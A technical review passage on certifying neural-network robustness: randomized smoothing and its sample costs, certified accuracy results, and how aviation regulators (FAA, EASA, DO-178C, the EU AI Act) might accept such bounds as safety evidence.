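Any valid lower bound on p_A can go into the formula, so the earlier margin bounds could be used without sampling risk. Suppose a proof shows that, under independent Gaussian noise with the same σ in every pixel, the margins over all rival classes stay positive with probability at least 1 − η. The smoothed classifier is then safe against perturbations of size up to −σΦ⁻¹(η), which is 3.7σ for PROVEN's usual tolerance of 10⁻⁴. However, these proofs work only for weak noise. In Wang and Tsiotras's tests on handwritten digits, σ was about 0.0007 per pixel, and a bound of 95 percent would give a radius of only about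 0.001.

### How far 100,000 samples can reach

Cohen and colleagues estimate p_A from samples. They run the network on 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the most common class, then on 100,000 new copies to compute a lower confidence limit for that class's probability. If the limit is one half or less, the algorithm abstains. They set the sampling risk δ to 0.001, so each image's guarantee holds with 99.9 percent confidence.

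Suppose all 100,000 answers agree. The zero-failure rule then gives the lower limit:

p_A = 0.001^(1/100,000) = 0.99993.

Since Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.8, the certified radius is 3.8σ. Even a network that gives the same answer everywhere, and so has an infinite true radius, can't get a larger certified radius from this many samples. Cohen and colleagues say 4σ requires roughly 100,000 samples, but their formula gives about 218,000. A radius of 5σ requires 24 million, and 6σ requires 7 billion.

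Multilevel splitting could reach such small error probabilities with far fewer runs. Cohen and colleagues considered the version by Webb and colleagues but did not use it, because it appeared to lack a formal guarantee at a stated confidence.

The deployed system must also estimate the vote each time it classifies an image. Cohen and colleagues use a test that abstains when the leading class is not far enough ahead. With σ = 0.25 and a risk of 0.001, their ImageNet classifier abstained on 12 percent of images when it used 100 noisy copies, 4 percent with 1,000 and 1 percent with 10,000. The certificate rules out a change in the winning class, but an attacker who moves an image almost to the certified radius may still bring the vote close to a tie and so make the system abstain often.

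### Samples plus a limit on how fast the margin can change

Another way to get a worst-case guarantee from samples applies to the original network and uses a proven upper bound L on the margin's Lipschitz constant. If a sampled point has a positive margin m, the margin is also positive at every point closer than m/L. If these neighbourhoods together cover the whole ball, no disturbance in the ball can make the rival class win.

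*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) includes a proof that covers the set with finitely many small balls and uses a Lipschitz constant to limit how much the loss can vary within each. Random samples can provide such a cover. If each of K small balls has a probability of at least q, then ln(K/δ)/q draws are enough to hit all of them with probability at least 1 − δ.

The number of balls needed grows too quickly with the radius. Suppose every sampled margin is m, so that each sample certifies a ball of radius h = m/L. The undisturbed image alone certifies radius h. With 784 inputs, a ball of radius 2h has 2⁷⁸⁴ times the volume, so doubling the radius takes at least 10²³⁶ samples. A 5 percent increase takes at least 4 × 10¹⁶, and a 1 percent increase takes at least 2,400.

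The method is practical for networks with few inputs. An ACAS Xu network has five, and a regular grid of 100,000 points can certify an ℓ∞ radius ten times as large as the one certified from the undisturbed input alone, provided that the margin at every grid point is at least as large as at the undisturbed input.

The proven constant L is essential. *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis* (2021) shows that without a smoothness assumption, some problems require arbitrarily many samples. Estimating L from the samples is not enough, because the estimates are not guaranteed to be upper bounds (*Sampling-based Reachability Analysis*, 2020). Samples that miss a small region of errors also miss the steep drop in the margin at its edge, so the estimate can be too low.

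A smaller proven constant helps more than extra samples, because halving L doubles the radius that a single run certifies. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computes proven constants that apply only within a given region around an input, and uses them to certify margins on handwritten digits. One can also design the network to have a small constant. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) surveys the first ten years of this approach. Both approaches give worst-case guarantees without random samples.

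Smoothing avoids the covering problem because it produces a function whose Lipschitz constant is known in advance. For any base network, Φ⁻¹(p_A) and Φ⁻¹(p_B) each change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. Their difference acts as a margin for the smoothed classifier and has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2/σ, so dividing the margin by 2/σ gives the certified radius. Sampling is needed only to estimate the margin at one point, so the number of samples doesn't depend on the number of pixels.

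### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certificate of at least that radius. It has risen considerably since 2019, mainly because researchers now remove much of the noise before passing the image to the base network. They do this with a diffusion model, a generative network trained to remove noise from images. Carlini and colleagues introduced diffusion models into smoothing in 2022.

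The denoiser sometimes estimates the noise wrongly and produces an image unlike those the classifier was trained on. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) therefore search for noise that causes especially harmful errors of this kind and train the classifier on the resulting images. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet.

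| ℓ2 radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Carlini and colleagues, 2022, fine-tuned | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 68% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 59% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 39% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 22% | 29% |

Within a radius of 1.0, an attacker can change 100 pixel values by 25 grey levels each, or 1,000 by 8. The 2025 figures come from only 100 images, so each has a standard error of 4 to 5 points. This makes the lead over the 2022 method less certain than the gain since 2019. Their use of 10,000 noisy copies per image also limits the radius to 3.2σ. At σ = 1, the network must give the same answer on all but three of the 10,000 copies to reach a radius of 3.0.

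On CIFAR-10, Hedayatnia and colleagues certify 69.6 percent of images at a radius of 0.25 and 46.6 percent at 1.0, compared with 61 and 22 percent for the original method. SmoothAdv, which added adversarial training to smoothing in 2019, still certifies more images at the smallest radius, 74.9 percent.

These certificates reduce ordinary accuracy because the classifier has to recognise images through heavy noise. The 2025 ImageNet classifier gets 79 percent of undisturbed images right at σ = 0.5 and 68 percent at σ = 1. For a rough comparison, the larger base classifier in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reaches 88.6 percent without smoothing. On CIFAR-10, the 2025 method gets 75.2 percent of undisturbed images right, whereas ordinary networks reach about 95 percent. The loss can also be uneven across classes. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed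 Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) cites a 2021 finding that smoothing shrinks decision regions and widens the differences in accuracy between classes.

The other large drawback of smoothing is the computation it requires. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) report in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* that smoothing still usually requires 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the network per image. They add that the base network usually has to be trained on noisy images, because certified accuracy otherwise falls sharply.

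Lin and colleagues report a method that is up to 494 times faster on small devices. They replace most of the network with a linear approximation around the undisturbed image, use it to estimate how the class scores vary under noise, and sample from the estimated distribution, which takes little compute. Their confidence limit accounts for the randomness of those samples but not for the error of the approximation. They justify the approximation for small disturbances, but on CIFAR-10 even noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical length of 14. Their certified accuracies are therefore not comparable with those in the table.

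### When the attacker can change every pixel

The smoothing radius is an ℓ2 distance, while many attacks are limited by ℓ∞ distance. With d pixel values, an ℓ∞ disturbance of ρ can have an ℓ2 length of ρ√d, so a certified ℓ2 radius of R protects against ℓ∞ disturbances only up to R/√d. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, the largest radius in the table, 3.0, protects against changes of just under two grey levels per pixel, while researchers commonly test attacks of eight. Certifying eight levels with 100,000 samples that all agree would require a σ of about 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

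Other noise distributions don't help much. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for a broad class of noise that is independent across pixels, the largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d if σ and the class probabilities stay the same. The proof considers a base network whose output depends only on the sum of the pixels. In high dimensions, the sum of many independent disturbances is close to Gaussian whatever their individual distributions, so changing those distributions gains little.

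Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, allow any noise distribution, including noise that is dependent across pixels. They prove that if the noise certifies a fixed ℓ∞ radius for every base network, its variance must grow in proportion to d in at least 99 percent of the pixels. They conclude that smoothing can do little better than using Gaussian noise and dividing the ℓ2 radius by √d.

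Uniform noise, which many of the margin bounds assume, gives even weaker protection against an attacker. If each pixel's noise is spread evenly between −b and b, Kumar and colleagues show that the certified ℓ∞ radius is always below 2b/d, even if the network classifies every noisy copy correctly. When every pixel shifts by ρ, the old and new noise cubes share only a fraction (1 − ρ/(2b))^d of their volume, and the network could give a different answer in the rest of the new cube. With b = 0.25 and d = 784 pixels, the limit is about a sixth of one grey level.

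For ℓ2 attacks, the number of pixels is less of an obstacle than *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) suggests. The paper cites an upper limit on the ℓ2 radius that contains a factor of 5/√d, and concludes that the radius shrinks as the input dimension d grows. But the limit multiplies this factor by a typical length of the noise, which for Gaussian noise grows in proportion to σ√d. At a fixed σ, the limit therefore stays near 5σ in high dimensions, unless the network's answers are almost unanimous.

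The ℓ∞ limits apply to certificates that use only the class probabilities and have to hold for every base network, so a method that uses more information about a particular network could do better. Cohen and colleagues also point out that higher-resolution images tolerate more noise. If each pixel becomes a block of k identical pixels, averaging over the block divides the noise variance by k, so σ² can grow k-fold without hiding more of the picture. This growth matches the increase required by Blum and colleagues' result, so higher resolution alone need not reduce the certified ℓ∞ radius.

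## What do safety regulators ask to see?

Civil aviation has unusually explicit numerical safety targets. Levy and Katz cite the strictest, a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, which applies to functions of the aircraft such as flight control. Engineers calculate failure rates for the hardware behind a function, but for the software they follow a prescribed development process. Neural networks fit neither approach well, and European regulators are now writing separate rules for them.

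### One in a billion flight hours

Under Section 25.1309 of the US rules for airliners, the more harm a system failure would cause, the rarer it must be. The Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives numbers for this rule. It is an advisory circular, so it describes one acceptable way to comply and is not law.

| Severity | Typical effect | Allowed frequency | Average probability per flight hour |
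|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | slightly more work for the crew | probable | about 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | significantly smaller safety margins | remote | about 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | serious or fatal injuries to a few people | extremely remote | about 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | extremely improbable | about 10⁻⁹ or less |

Manufacturers don't have to calculate a rate for minor failures. For hazardous and catastrophic failures, the FAA may accept a calculated rate up to three times the limit.

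The figure of 10⁻⁹ goes back to the British rules for Concorde in the 1960s. Regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems. This gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all system failures together. Adding up every hazard was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹.

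Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, gives a second derivation of the 10⁻⁹ figure. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10⁷ hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten possible catastrophic failures, a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour for each failure means about one catastrophe in the life of the fleet. Rushby notes that recent aircraft types have production runs in the thousands. By the same arithmetic, a fleet of 5,000 would suffer about 50 catastrophes if every failure occurred at exactly the permitted rate. The FAA has kept the 10⁻⁹ figure because it considers the safety achieved in service acceptable, and it does not treat the figure as a target for the accident rate.

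The FAA requires more than a calculated rate below 10⁻⁹. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may be able to cause a catastrophe, and designers must assume that any one component will fail. Several failures count as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Two computers running the same neural network on the same camera image would probably make the same mistake, so the second would be a poor backup. If experience indicates that a catastrophic failure can happen, a favourable calculation is not enough for approval.

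### From flight hours to single predictions

A component can fail far more often than 10⁻⁹ per hour if a catastrophe also requires something else to fail. In one of the FAA's examples, a hidden fault is present with a probability of 1/1000, and the remaining equipment may then fail at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, which gives a combined rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. The same calculation could in principle apply to a network with an independent monitor.

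A component that makes many decisions, by contrast, needs a lower error probability for each one. Suppose a network classifies ten images per second, or 36,000 per hour, and any error would be catastrophic. To keep the sum of the error probabilities within 10⁻⁹ per hour, the average probability per image must be at most 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴. The tolerated failure probability η in a margin bound applies to one random disturbance of one input, so comparing it with the aviation limit requires knowing how many inputs arrive in an hour and what happens after an error.

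The manufacturer must also know how often the disturbance occurs. The FAA publishes accepted probabilities for some conditions. For icing from unusually large water drops, the figure is 10⁻² per flight hour, so a system that fails only in such icing is allowed to fail in about one encounter in 10 million. For ordinary icing, the manufacturer must use a probability of 1. Where the FAA has no accepted figure, the manufacturer must either assume that the condition is always present or justify a lower probability.

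This calculation does not cover deliberate attacks. The circular's definition of external events includes gusts, lightning and bird strikes but excludes "sabotage or other similar intentional acts". The FAA therefore accepts a probability as part of the evidence about accidental failures, along with engineering judgement and a design that can survive single failures.

### Software is judged by how it was developed

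The FAA distinguishes a failure, in which a part stops working as intended, from an error, such as a design mistake. Engineers can estimate how often a pump will wear out. A design error is present from the first flight and causes trouble whenever the right circumstances arise. Exhaustive tests can find such errors in simple equipment, but complex software has too many possible states to test them all.

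Measuring the failure rate directly would take too long. The zero-failure rule requires 4.6 billion hours of testing without a failure to show with 99 percent confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour, which would take one machine about 525,000 years.

Developers instead use "development assurance", a programme of planning, reviews and tests that becomes more demanding as the possible harm increases. For software, the usual guideline is DO-178C, from 2011. Its levels run from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E. The previous version, DO-178B, has 66 objectives for level A, 65 for level B, 57 for level C and 28 for level D, by Rushby's count. People outside the development team must do some of the checks. Regulators approve the software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine.

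This system suits conventional code better than neural networks, as one objective at level A shows. Engineers write tests from the software's requirements, then check whether those tests exercise the decisions in the code thoroughly enough. If some code never runs, either the requirements are incomplete or the code has no purpose. A neural network's behaviour, however, comes from its weights, and no requirement corresponds to a particular weight. Testing the network on one photograph might exercise nearly every line of the program that runs it, but would reveal very little about how the network handles other photographs.

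Rushby points out that each severity category has a permitted failure rate, but the objectives all concern correctness. He finds it puzzling that more evidence of correctness should mean a lower failure rate.

He finds an answer in work by Bertolini and Strigini and by Littlewood. They consider the probability that software is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. More checking can raise this probability. If the software is imperfect with probability q, and imperfect software fails with probability f in a given hour, the overall probability of failure is

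P[failure in an hour] = q × f.

With q = 10⁻⁴ and f = 10⁻⁵, the product qf is 10⁻⁹, though q is a matter of judgement and nobody can measure it. For a classifier known to make dangerous errors, q is 1, so the product is low only if the failure rate f is low. DO-178C's objectives were not designed to measure that rate.

Aviation software has a very good safety record. Rushby wrote in 2011 that no crash in passenger service had been attributed to a software error, and Levy and Perl make a similar claim in 2026 about software certified under DO-178. Whether such claims hold depends on what counts as a software error. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave false readings. The software met its requirements, but the requirements were unsafe. It would still count as faulty under Rushby's definition of perfection, which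 compares software with what the requirements should have been.

Levy and Perl cite aviation as proof that regulators can set verifiable numerical thresholds for highly complex systems. This is true of aircraft functions, but for software the threshold mainly determines how much development work is required. Regulators don't measure a program's failure rate and compare it with the 10⁻⁹ threshold.

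DO-178C allows other kinds of evidence. The outline in the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) includes robustness tests, which check how software handles abnormal inputs. It also lists exhaustive input testing, software reliability models and service history under "alternative methods". A supplement, DO-333, covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof. According to Rushby, a developer who proposes an alternative to one of the objectives must show that it serves the same purpose. This can be difficult because the guideline often doesn't state the purpose.

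### Noise and bad weather in EASA's guidance

Katz, Levy and colleagues (2024) report in *DEM*, a paper on flagging unreliable predictions, that aviation authorities consider guidelines such as DO-178 inapplicable to neural networks. They add that researchers have discussed certifying networks to levels C and D, but that no network has reached level A.

In its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects existing software guidance to cover the program that runs the finished network, but it says some hardware, such as graphics processors, needs new guidance. For the data and the training, it adds a process called learning assurance. The paper covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. It is not binding, but it indicates what EASA is likely to expect from developers.

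Several of its objectives bear on robustness:

| Objective | What the developer should check | Evidence EASA expects |
|---|---|---|
| LM-14 | whether predicted limits on the network's errors hold on test data | a record that the limits are valid |
| IMP-06 | whether adapting the network to the aircraft's computer has damaged its properties | special methods, such as formal verification |
| IMP-08 | how well the adapted network performs on test data | measurements that feed into the safety assessment |
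| IMP-09 | whether the network is stable under fluctuations such as sensor noise | checks of normal, unusual and extreme cases |
| IMP-10 | whether the network is robust in adverse conditions such as snow and fog | test cases, some with inputs unlike those expected in use |

Probabilistic margin bounds are closest to IMP-09, EASA's stability objective. EASA asks developers to consider the disturbances they anticipate in operation, but the objective does not specify a noise distribution, a radius or a tolerated failure probability. It also does not specify whether the checks should produce a proof, a probability or a list of passed tests.

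EASA says developers should check the network's stability throughout the operating domain, the range of conditions for which they designed the system, and later confirm that they covered all of it. For performance, they should cover every pair of operating parameters. If there are ten parameters, such as visibility and time of day, with four settings each, there are more than a million complete combinations but only 720 pairs of settings, and each test covers 45 pairs. Pairwise coverage is therefore manageable, but it can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions coincide, such as fog, darkness and a wet runway.

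Before a network can run on an aircraft, engineers may convert it to another format or use less precise arithmetic. The resulting small rounding differences could change a prediction whose margin is close to zero. For IMP-06, EASA expects developers to need specific verification methods, possibly including formal proofs, to show that such changes have preserved the properties they established earlier. This is narrower than proving that the original network is safe.

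Katz and colleagues write that EASA's roadmap for AI calls for robustness to "adversarial conditions", and conclude that resistance to adversarial inputs will be crucial for certification. However, the robustness objective in the concept paper refers to "adverse conditions", and its examples are bad weather and unusual inputs, not deliberate attacks. The concept paper covers information security in a separate chapter, so meeting IMP-09 and IMP-10 does not by itself address attacks.

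### The AI Act covers attacks but sets no failure rate

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies across industries. As Levy and Perl explain, providers of "high-risk" systems must assess whether those systems conform to the Act, arrange human oversight and keep extensive technical documentation. Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires systems to be resilient to errors and faults and, separately, to outsiders who try to manipulate them, including with inputs designed to make a model err. Both random disturbances and deliberate attacks are therefore relevant under the Act.

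The AI Act has no equivalent of aviation's table of failure rates. Levy and Perl find the same gap in the US government's voluntary framework for managing AI risk and in the Council of Europe's AI convention. None of the three sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk or provides a technical method for checking whether a system meets that limit. They cite the legal scholar Ebers, who objects that providers under the Act largely certify themselves. A provider could offer a probability as evidence, but would first have to argue for a particular noise distribution and tolerance.

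For aviation, EASA is turning the Act's general requirements into more detailed ones. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a formal proposal containing specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA says the specifications respond to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and expects them to maintain the current level of safety. The consultation lasted three months. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, to apply the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says the requirements will depend on how much authority an AI system has and how seriously it could affect safety.

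In a status paper prepared for a conference in September, EASA (2026) describes a framework still under development. It had published a proposed third issue of its concept paper on 3 June. In the status paper, it asks for evidence that a system works safely within its declared operating domain, including robustness tests and a clear link to the aircraft's safety assessment. It suggests that authorities ask whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and extreme conditions, and how the operator will detect cyber threats, misuse and changes in the data after the system enters service. A certificate issued before deployment can't show on its own how the operator will detect these problems.

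### The industry standard is still a draft

Developers also need agreed procedures for meeting such requirements. SAE International, an engineering association, and EUROCAE, a European body that writes aviation standards, formed a joint committee in 2019 to develop them. The committee's main document, designated both ARP6983 and ED-324, will cover the development and assurance of aircraft and ground equipment that uses machine learning. EASA wrote in its 2024 concept paper that its advice on how to comply will draw on the committee's progress.

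ED-324 has taken longer than planned. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish it in June 2026, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft, which it called a "process standard". EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

Like DO-178C, the new standard will rely mainly on a development process. It is due at the end of 2026, as is a separate report on information security that the committee is preparing. Supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027, so even if the standard appears on time, developers will wait another six months for examples of how to apply it.

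## Are these bounds fit to serve as certification evidence?

A camera that takes 30 frames a second gives a network 108,000 images to classify every hour. To meet a limit of 10⁻⁹ errors per hour, the network's error probability per frame can be at most 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁵, or about one in 100 trillion. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) makes the same conversion for flight software. If a program handles ten inputs a second and may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour flight, its failure probability per input can be at most 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵.

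Failure-free sampling can't reach such probabilities. Showing η = 10⁻⁹ for one photograph at a sampling risk of 10⁻⁵ already takes 11.5 billion runs. The camera's allowance would require 1.2 × 10¹⁵ runs, or about 3,900 years on a computer that runs the network 10,000 times a second.

An analytic tail bound is far less sensitive to η, because η enters only through the square root of its logarithm. In the linear example with 784 pixels, tightening η from 10⁻⁹ to 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ shrinks the Hoeffding radius from 0.055 to 0.044, which is still about three and a half times the worst-case radius. The gain over the worst-case radius is much smaller for deep networks. For the seven-layer CIFAR network in PROVEN's tests, the radius at η = 10⁻⁴ was only 11 percent larger. An engineer could get a failure probability of exactly zero there by accepting a slightly smaller radius, so the probabilistic bound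 adds little.

Such a tiny η also depends entirely on the noise model. Suppose the bound assumes independent noise, but one frame in a million contains a reflection that changes many pixels together, and one in a hundred of those frames causes an error. The error rate is then at least 10⁻⁸, about a million times the certified figure, even if the bound was derived carefully.

### When a wrong frame is not yet a failure

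The allowance of 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per frame is always strict enough, but it needs to be that strict only if errors on different frames are independent and every wrong frame counts as a failure. Neither condition is realistic. Neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene, and a scratch on the lens persists from frame to frame, so errors come in runs. If a typical error lasts one second, 30 wrong frames count as one incident and the allowance rises to 2.8 × 10⁻¹³.

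A braking system also need not act on a single frame. Suppose it fails only after three wrong frames in a row. If errors are independent, the allowed error rate would rise by a factor of two billion, to 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ per frame, and about 550,000 failure-free runs could establish that rate at δ = 10⁻⁵. But if each wrong frame has an even chance of leading to another, errors may begin on at most one frame in 27 trillion, which is only four times the rate allowed when a single wrong frame causes failure.

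Redundancy has the same attraction and weakness. Butler and Finelli consider a majority vote among three versions of a program, each wrong on one input in a million. If the versions fail independently, at least two are wrong together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input a second, the probability that the vote fails is 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. If the failures aren't independent, Butler and Finelli estimate that the hourly probability could be anywhere from zero to about 1 percent.

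Experiments can show that failures are not independent, but they can hardly confirm independence at these levels. Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written programs on a million inputs, and the programs failed together far more often than independence predicts. But if joint failures happen once in ten million hours, a century of testing will most likely show none, and the engineer may wrongly conclude that the versions are independent. Networks trained on the same photographs seem even less likely to fail independently than programs written by different teams.

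A simple monitor may be a better partner for a network than a second network. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, extend an approach for two-channel systems that doesn't require measuring how the channels' failures depend on each other. One channel has a low failure rate, and the other is simple enough that engineers can argue it is probably free of faults. They then multiply the first channel's failure probability by the probability that the second is imperfect. The second channel could be a conventional program that uses radar to check the distance to an obstacle, although it would have to detect every danger that the camera network might miss.

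The target also depends on what the system does. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, recommend a failure rate for a system in continuous control and a probability of failure on demand for one that acts only in an emergency, such as a reactor's shutdown system. An automatic emergency brake needs an hourly rate for false alarms, which can happen at any moment, and a probability of failure on demand for missed pedestrians, which can happen only when someone is in the way. If someone is in the way once in 10,000 hours, a limit of 10⁻⁹ missed emergencies per hour allows one miss in 100,000 emergencies. That target is strict, but a large simulation could test it.

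### What testing can show

Testing many copies of a program at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not enough. For a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission, Butler and Finelli calculate that 10,000 copies would run for 114 years on average before the first failure. Faster testing helps only systems that receive inputs rarely. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a month needs 16 days of testing. A flight controller already handles at least ten inputs a second, so testing at that rate saves no time.

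Tests of a network under noise have two advantages over such tests. The network can usually run much faster than the camera delivers pictures, and nobody has to work out the right answer, because small noise should leave the original prediction unchanged. Butler and Finelli point out that judging each answer often takes longer than running the program. But adding noise only produces altered copies of existing pictures, not new pictures of streets, runways or patients.

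Littlewood and Strigini stress that test inputs must statistically match those the program receives in use. A reliability figure applies to a program in a particular environment, and they know of no way to convert it into a figure for another. So for a margin bound, even a correct value of η for uniform noise does not give a failure rate for fog.

Finding and repairing faults has diminishing returns. After 40 failures of one command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini report, the total testing time was 22 times the average time to the next failure. After 130 failures it was 70 times, so each gain in reliability required proportionally more testing. Repairs remove the frequent faults first and leave the rare ones. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and retraining a network is an especially drastic repair because it can change every weight.

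They conclude that no known method can validate ultra-high dependability in systems that rely on complex software. Combining tests with other evidence raises the dependability that engineers can justify, but not enough. They still consider it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical targets where engineers quantify other risks. There is a similar tension in IEC 61508, a general industrial safety standard. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding level while noting how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

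### From one photograph to the operating domain

A certificate for a system has to cover the inputs the system will meet across its operating domain. In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) sample images and, for each one, measure the network's confidence (its softmax score for the predicted class) and the distance to the nearest input that gets a different class. They obtain the distance from an "oracle", which can be a formal verifier or an attack.

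They then ask how often a confident prediction has a low robustness. For a confidence level κ and a distance ρ, the bad images are those with a confidence of at least κ and a distance below ρ. An ε-net is a sample that contains at least one bad image for every pair (ρ, κ) whose bad images have a total probability of ε or more. If the sample contains no bad image for some pair, their probability must therefore be below ε. Dividing by p_min, a lower limit on the share of images with a confidence of at least κ, gives

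P[distance(X) < ρ | confidence(X) ≥ κ] < ε/p_min.

The required sample doesn't grow with the number of pixels or the size of the network, because the bad regions are simple shapes in a plane whose coordinates are distance and confidence. With ε = 10⁻⁴, p_min = 0.01 and 99 percent confidence, it takes 989,534 images. The guarantee is then that fewer than 1 percent of predictions above a given confidence level have a robustness below the stated distance. Fixing a single pair (ρ, κ) in advance would reduce the sample to about 53,000 images for the same ε, so most of the sample is needed to cover all pairs at once. For ε = 10⁻⁹, the formula requires about 170 billion images, each with its own attack or proof.

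Unlike PROVEN or RoMA, this method takes its probability over images and can account for the worst-case perturbation of each one. It then bounds the share of images that an attacker could exploit within the stated distance, but only if the oracle is formal. The PGD attack may miss the nearest failure, so with PGD as the oracle, the guarantee covers only the share of images that PGD can break within that distance.

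The method also requires independent samples from the real distribution of images. Blohm and colleagues prove a version for samples from an approximation of that distribution. The limit becomes (ε + Λ)/(p_min − Λ), where Λ is the total variation distance between the two distributions, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. With the settings above, a Λ of just 0.001 raises the limit from 1 percent to 12 percent. A limit of 10⁻⁹ would require an even smaller Λ, and it is hard to see how anyone could verify that for photographs of traffic.

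Blohm and colleagues tested 40 networks on handwritten digits and small photographs, the largest with about 9.5 million parameters. Each dataset contains at most 70,000 images, so they generated more samples by adding Gaussian noise to validation images. In 211 of 230 runs, the results on separate test images were consistent with the guarantee. The other 19 runs, or 8 percent, violated it, although the stated risk was 1 percent. Blohm and colleagues attribute most of these violations to a few unrepresentative splits of the data. This is plausible, but a regulator would also have to rely on the available data, which might be unrepresentative too.

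*Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) defines tower robustness as the probability that a network correctly classifies a random point in the neighbourhood of a random image. The name comes from the tower law, by which this probability equals the average, over all images, of the probability of a correct classification near each image.

For each image they use an exact binomial test to check whether the share of wrong answers nearby is at most κ. If a share P of the images pass at a significance level α, their lower bound on tower robustness is

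(1 − κ)(P − α)/(1 + α).

At the default settings of κ = α = 0.1, the lower bound can't exceed 74 percent even if every image passes. A sign error in the derivation makes the bound lower than necessary, though it remains valid when P is the true share. Smaller values of κ and α give better results. The best lower bound for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255 was just over 90 percent, for a network trained with CVaR. The second best was slightly above 80 percent.

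Counting correct answers directly would be simpler. If someone adds one random disturbance to each of 10,000 independent test images, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 99 percent lower confidence limit only 1.5 percentage points below the observed share of correct answers. Both methods measure an average, so a classifier can have a tower robustness of 99.9 percent and still fail on every picture of one rare kind of vehicle.

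### Letting the regulator fix the number

Levy and Perl propose certifying a system in two stages. First, a public authority sets an acceptable failure probability and the disturbances the system must withstand. Then the developer applies RoMA to single inputs and gRoMA to categories, and the system passes if the estimated upper bound on its failure rate does not exceed the acceptable probability. They compare the first stage to setting a speed limit, since society accepts some accidents in return for mobility.

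The division is useful because it separates a value judgement from a measurement and makes the judgement public before anyone sees the test results. Another laboratory can repeat the test without the network's weights, and the developer must repeat it after each material update. These benefits do not depend on RoMA, since the authority could equally accept failure-free sampling or a PROVEN certificate in the second stage.

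Their case study is an automatic emergency brake with an overall limit of 10⁻⁹ per operating hour. They divide this limit among glare, scratches on the lens and thermal noise in the sensor:

Σ ωᵢ P[failure | disturbance i] ≤ 10⁻⁹,

where the exposure weight ωᵢ describes how often disturbance i occurs. Thermal noise is always present, so its weight is 1.

The units in this formula don't match. The right-hand side is a rate per hour, but RoMA estimates the probability of failure for one random disturbance of one image. If a network that processes 30 frames a second failed with probability 10⁻⁹ on each frame, it would make an error about once in 9,300 hours, roughly 100,000 times as often as the limit allows. The formula works only if someone first converts the per-frame probability into an hourly rate and decides which errors cause accidents.

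gRoMA also tests only images that the network classifies correctly before the disturbance. A network that overlooks one pedestrian in ten in perfect conditions could therefore pass, as long as noise rarely changed its correct answers. Accuracy needs a limit of its own.

Levy and Perl report no test images, network or measured failure rate for the brake. They call the study a proof of concept and say that full validation would require a real deployed system. Yet they write that the study validates the method's statistical properties under industrially realistic conditions, which a worked description can't do. They note that developers can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the sample size in advance, but at 10⁻⁹ this would only confirm that the test can't be carried out in practice.

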